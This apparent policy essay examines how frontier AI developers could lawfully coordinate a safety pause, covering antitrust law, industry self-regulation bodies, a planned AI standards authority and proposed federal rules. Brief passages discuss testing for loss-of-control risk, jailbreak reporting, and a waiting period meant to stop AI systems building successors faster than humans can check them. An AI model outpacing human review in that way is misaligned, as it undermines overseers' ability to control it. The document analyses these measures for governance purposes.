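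One expert preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can change guidance more easily. The same expert doubted that agencies could weigh a loss of competition against a gain in safety, citing the Supreme Court's decision about engineers who refused to compete on price. If agencies can't do that, they can't do much to support a pause, since safety is the main reason to have one. They could still explain how developers can lawfully run a common test or report a jailbreak.

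Most critics and supporters of a waiver agree that developers should be able to warn each other about technical dangers. They disagree about how much legal uncertainty discourages this. Kanter is probably right that the law allows these warnings, and Felstead is probably right that cautious lawyers may advise against them anyway. Clear guidance would largely satisfy both of them.

The harder disagreement is about slowing down. Kanter's view makes sense if safety mainly depends on each company fixing its own products. A can add safeguards to its model without consulting anyone, but those safeguards don't protect A from commercial pressure after E's release, or the public from E. Khan would have the government use existing law against E. That would be better than asking four competitors to restrain a fifth, if E has broken a law and the government can act in time.

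They also disagree about who should set the limit. An exemption would let the companies negotiate it, and they would have an interest in a limit that suits their own models. A law would leave the decision to people who don't sell AI, though the companies could still lobby them. The companies also wouldn't need an exemption for a pause that the law required. The main reason to want an exemption is therefore that Congress may not pass a suitable law before developers need to slow down. But Congress would have to pass the exemption too, and that may not be any quicker.

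### European and British law

An American exemption wouldn't protect developers from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to agreements that affect competition in the EU, even if American companies make them in California. It expressly covers agreements to limit technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and customers can sue for their losses, though EU law doesn't provide for treble damages.

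The Commission's 2021 decision on diesel emissions shows how it might view an agreement about technology. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group were developing systems that use a liquid called AdBlue to remove harmful nitrogen oxides from exhaust. For more than five years, they coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. They also assured each other that none would clean emissions more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

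The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had condemned a cartel solely for limiting technical development. But it did not object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck of the AdBlue tank.

AI developers would come closest to repeating this offence if they agreed that none of them would build stronger safeguards than the law required. A joint pause has the opposite purpose, because it limits capability to make safety easier. That is an important difference, but the pause would still limit technical development, so the developers would need to use the exception in Article 101(3). It has four conditions:

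1. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Safer models might count, if the developers can show that the pause will produce them.
2. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. This is easier to show for a hospital that buys AI models than for one that only suffers attacks from them.
3. The restriction must be indispensable. The developers would have to show why they couldn't each pause alone, and why the pause had to last as long as it did.
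4. The agreement must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A short pause in training looks better than a ban on releases, because the developers can keep competing with the models they already have.

A court can apply these conditions without the Commission's prior approval, but the companies have to prove that they meet them. For a novel question, they can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter. The Commission doesn't have to write one, and the letter doesn't bind courts.

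The Commission also automatically exempts some joint research. The exemption usually covers competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and it doesn't allow them to limit output. Two of five equally large frontier developers would therefore be too big to use it, as they would be under ICLE's proposal for the United States.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation among competitors offer a more promising argument. Their chapter on sustainability recognises that a company may be unable to act alone because it would lose business to less responsible rivals. A faces the same problem if it pauses while B continues. The guidelines also favour standards that are open to everyone and leave each company free to do more, which would suit a common safety test. But the Commission wrote this chapter for problems such as pollution and poor working conditions, and might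 not extend it to AI safety.

European officials may also be sceptical of the argument for a pause. The EU's top antitrust enforcer has said competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Customers can leave a careless developer if they have others to choose from.

The UK has its own, almost identical prohibition and exception in the Competition Act 1998, so EU approval wouldn't make an agreement legal there. Since 2023, companies planning an environmental agreement have been able to ask the UK's Competition and Markets Authority for informal advice. The authority doesn't expect to fine companies that disclosed the relevant facts and addressed any concerns it raised. This policy doesn't cover AI safety or prevent private lawsuits, but the authority could offer AI developers something similar without new legislation, starting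 with agreements to use common tests and share warnings about jailbreaks.

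## Building a body that can discipline its members

Permission to cooperate wouldn't give A, B, C and D any power over E. For that, they would need an organisation that can find out what E is doing and make it stop. The US nuclear and chemical industries each set up an organisation to police their own companies after a disaster. The nuclear organisation was backed by inspectors, insurers and a powerful regulator, while the chemical one relied at first on little more than peer pressure.

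### How nuclear companies policed each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They believed that one more serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, hence the title of the main study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994). A 1975 law also required every reactor owner to help pay for a serious accident at any other reactor.

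INPO regularly inspects each plant with a team of its own staff and engineers borrowed from other companies. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. Rees describes a closed annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the executives how each company had scored. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

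Embarrassment and insurance weren't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and closed the plant. INPO's president then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the company's chairman and its president soon left. Rees calls the NRC the "gorilla in the closet" because INPO rarely had to mention it but everyone knew it was there.

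Emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants became much rarer during the 1980s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably helped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time, and there was no group of American plants outside INPO to compare with.

AI developers would find parts of this hard to copy. Power companies in the 1980s mostly had their own territories, so an engineer from one could inspect another without learning much that would win customers. If B's engineers inspected A, they might see the design of A's next model. An AI body would need its own experts, who are expensive. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements that offer entry-level staff around $400,000. At that salary, 100 inspectors would cost $40 million a year, four times the figure ChinaTalk gives for the whole of CAISI.

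INPO argued for secrecy on the grounds that plant staff would be less frank if outsiders could read its reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold some of them from a campaign group. Secrecy would also help AI developers be honest with inspectors, but customers and the public would have to trust that the inspectors were doing their job.

### A chemical programme without sanctions

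In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. Four years later, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, launched Responsible Care. Every member had to sign up to principles and follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, transport and plant safety. Executives met in regional groups to compare their progress. But members assessed themselves, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

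Academics disagreed about whether this would work. Some expected shared norms and the example of leading companies to improve the others' conduct. Others expected careless companies to join for the reputation and change nothing. King and Lenox tested both predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on roughly 3,600 factories owned by about 1,500 chemical firms.

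The US government makes factories report how much of each toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity and estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally release. A factory that released 80 units when the norm was 100 counted as relatively clean. They combined each firm's factory scores into a single score, then compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year, allowing for other differences between the firms.

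They found no evidence that Responsible Care had made its members improve faster. Members actually improved more slowly than non-members.

Companies chose whether to join, so the slower improvement might partly reflect the kind of company that joined. The companies also reported the data themselves, and a member that took the programme seriously might have counted its releases more thoroughly. But a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), reached a similar conclusion. It compared members' plants with similar non-member plants between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9%.

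A programme without sanctions can also attract the wrong members, because a company with a bad record has the most to gain from a respectable label. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared programmes run by four trade associations and found that heavier polluters were more likely to join, except where the association had explicit sanctions. From 2005, the chemical industry's association required its members to get certificates from outside auditors.

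Executives in both industries felt pressure from their peers, so peer pressure alone can't explain why INPO seems to have done better. INPO's inspectors visited plants, and a company that ignored them had to worry about its insurer and the NRC. Two cases can't show which of these mattered most, although Peach Bottom suggests that the regulator did.

### What the Frontier Model Forum lacks

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing frontier developers have to a body that can discipline its members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It funds safety research and publishes advice on testing. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities.

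That agreement is useful when the members want the same thing. For example, it gives A somewhere to report a jailbreak that works on everybody's models. But the Forum has announced no power to inspect a member, fine it, or stop it from releasing a model. It also has no power over companies that haven't joined. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes xAI as the only major frontier lab that hasn't, so the Forum couldn't even have threatened to expel xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report.

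Expulsion is a weak deterrent unless the member would lose something valuable. Suppose E saves $50 million a year by skipping safeguards, and the Forum has a 60% chance of catching it. If membership is worth $5 million a year to E, its expected loss from cheating is only $3 million. But if E earns $100 million a year from hospitals and banks that will buy only from members, its expected loss is $60 million, and E does better to comply. Customers and insurers can therefore give a private body much of its power over members, as long as each decides independently, because a joint refusal to deal with E may break antitrust law.

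### The body that three rivals were planning

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a stronger option, a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokers. According to TechCentral, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats.

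The Information reported on 24 September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intended to set up the body themselves, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

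李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the most detailed summary of The Information's report. The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The working group hadn't settled who could be a member, or whether the body would test models itself or leave that to CAISI. The group had discussed candidates for the top jobs, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but hadn't approached all of them.

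OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. By early December there was no reliable report that the body had launched, and nobody had said what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

On paper, the four organisations look like this:

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority |
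|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the members? | INPO's staff and engineers from other companies | Mostly the members themselves | Nobody on the Forum's behalf | Accredited auditors and outside testers; the body's own role is undecided |
| What does a bad member risk? | Embarrassment, higher premiums and the regulator's attention | Other members' disapproval | Other members' disapproval | Unknown |
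| Does a regulator back it up? | Yes, the NRC can close a plant | Pollution laws apply, but nobody enforces the codes | No | Not under the September plan |

FINRA differs from the other four bodies because federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong, so a firm that FINRA expels has to close that business. A developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling its models. Without the federal oversight that Hassabis originally wanted, the labs would be copying FINRA's committees and rule books but not the legal requirement that makes brokers obey.

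In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before its government overseer, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had reviewed the decision. An AI body with the power to keep models off the market would probably need a similar overseer.

The private version has supporters. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI companies need independent standards and auditing rather than a regulator controlled by the White House. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies as a largely positive step towards self-regulation. Their case is stronger if one fears that a president might use an AI agency against companies he dislikes. But a body that answers only to its members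 can't do much about a developer that refuses to join.

### Laws that reach developers who never joined

The EU already has such powers. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which frontier models exceed. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

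The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test the model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A law can bind developers that would refuse to join a voluntary body. The Act's code of practice, for example, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act. A developer can avoid the Act by staying out of Europe, but it would give up a very large market.

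American states can only threaten smaller penalties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year. SpaceXAI may have judged that a possible breach was worth the risk.

Illinois has also passed an audit law for AI developers. An audit requirement can apply to a company that avoids every industry body, but someone still has to decide what the auditor measures and what happens if the company fails. A private body could be most useful here. A legislature can order E to undergo an audit without knowing how to test a model for cyberattack capability, and the Standards Authority could write the test and accredit the people who run it. Accounting works similarly in the United States, where the law requires public companies to be audited and a private board writes most of the accounting rules.

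Congress could do this for the whole country, and it can draft legislation quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the Frontier Act went from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks. Passing the bill has been slower.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out what he wants in a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. The law would apply only to frontier companies, and it would have five parts:

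1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, not just when they release it, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test each model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block its training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier developer takes embedded evaluators.
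4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't propose any levels.

These principles would provide much of what INPO had and the planned Standards Authority lacks. Every company would have inspectors inside it, backed by a regulator with the power to say no. Amodei argues that voluntary rules aren't enough because one company that ignores them could endanger everybody. In a passage thezvi quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

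The waiting period is the most unusual part. It is meant to stop AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can check them. If each new model has to help build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four, however fast the models work. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself would allow up to 26. The effect depends on how long the building takes:

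| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 a year | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A 90-day wait therefore cuts the number of generations by about a third if each takes six months to build, but by three quarters if each takes one month. As with Anthropic's own wait, the cut would be smaller in practice because developers could keep using an older model.

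Companies could also avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps. If "much more capable" meant 30% better on some index, three successive 10% improvements would pass that threshold without triggering a wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that did trigger a wait. They would also need embedded evaluators to see which model a company's researchers were actually using.

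Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei wants legally enforceable standards for the whole frontier industry. OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, and the two companies differ mainly on who should set the rules. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI wants labs to agree on capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The proposal gives governments no specific role. This fits Altman's reported comment to staff in September that the industry would have to create a standards body without relying on the US government to lead (Business Today).

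Any enforcer would need a way to measure capability. OpenAI proposed combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, with other tests. Amodei called this a step towards a common yardstick. But OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

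Some critics think Amodei's principles are too weak. thezvi supports testing and audits but wants to know how they would be enforced, since every major lab already tests its models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, which a waiting period would not do.

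Others doubt that Anthropic will fight for its own proposals. Amodei now says that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. But Diario TI notes that a draft bill from Anthropic, which came to light in October, would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the company's lobbying aimed at minimal oversight, whatever its essays proposed. Legislators can test this by putting the stronger version in a bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

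### Who writes the rules

The usual objection to all these schemes is that the leading companies would use them to keep others out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but CNA quotes him as saying the disagreement is about who should draft them, who can take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

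Karpf similarly complains that Amodei's September plan would have the government require practices Anthropic has already adopted, so most of the burden of changing would fall on its rivals. He also thinks embedded evaluators will fail without government power behind them. Bank supervisors can be tough because the law places them in banks and their agencies can impose huge fines. He argues that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there.

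Ownership ties between the companies make neutral judgement even harder. aicentral reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and that Amazon and Alphabet have large stakes in Anthropic. If the Standards Authority had to decide whether Anthropic's model was safe, Google's representative would be voting on a competitor that Google's parent partly owns. It is hard to say which way that would bias the vote, but a bias in either direction would worry Cohere.

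Membership can also give companies a competitive advantage. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's group for finding weaknesses in critical software, gave its members access to the Mythos model when the public had none. This was a sensible precaution, but it also gave members a tool their competitors couldn't buy. A standards body that controlled such access would have a powerful way to discipline E, but it could use that power just as effectively to hold back a start-up.

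Hassabis's design addresses some of this. Most of the board would be independent, open-source developers would have a representative, and start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The rules would apply to any frontier model, open or closed, from any country. But TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to take part.

The details could easily undo these protections. On a board of nine with five independent members, a rule that discipline needs six votes would let the other four block it. An independent majority also offers little protection if the three largest labs choose the independent members. An exemption for start-ups is safe only if it depends on what a model can do, because a small company can release a dangerous one. The September plan seems to meet this condition. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would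 probably be left out of the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the body's funding, and nuclear companies pay for INPO too. Relying on industry money is a problem mainly if a company can cut its payments after a bad report. A fixed levy, based on revenue and collected years in advance, would make that difficult.

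FINRA also generally has to publish a proposed rule for comment and get the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval, so a small broker can object before the rule takes effect. When the labs went ahead with the September plan without government oversight, they lost the means to punish an outsider like E and also this check on themselves, which small developers would have particular reason to want back.

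The body would also want to give members a right of appeal, but the timing is awkward. If E can keep selling its model during an appeal, criminals may have it for months, but if E has to withdraw the model first, a mistaken or malicious accusation could ruin a small company before anyone hears its side. A regulator could suspend a release for a week or two based on two independent tests, and then have to justify any longer ban to a judge.
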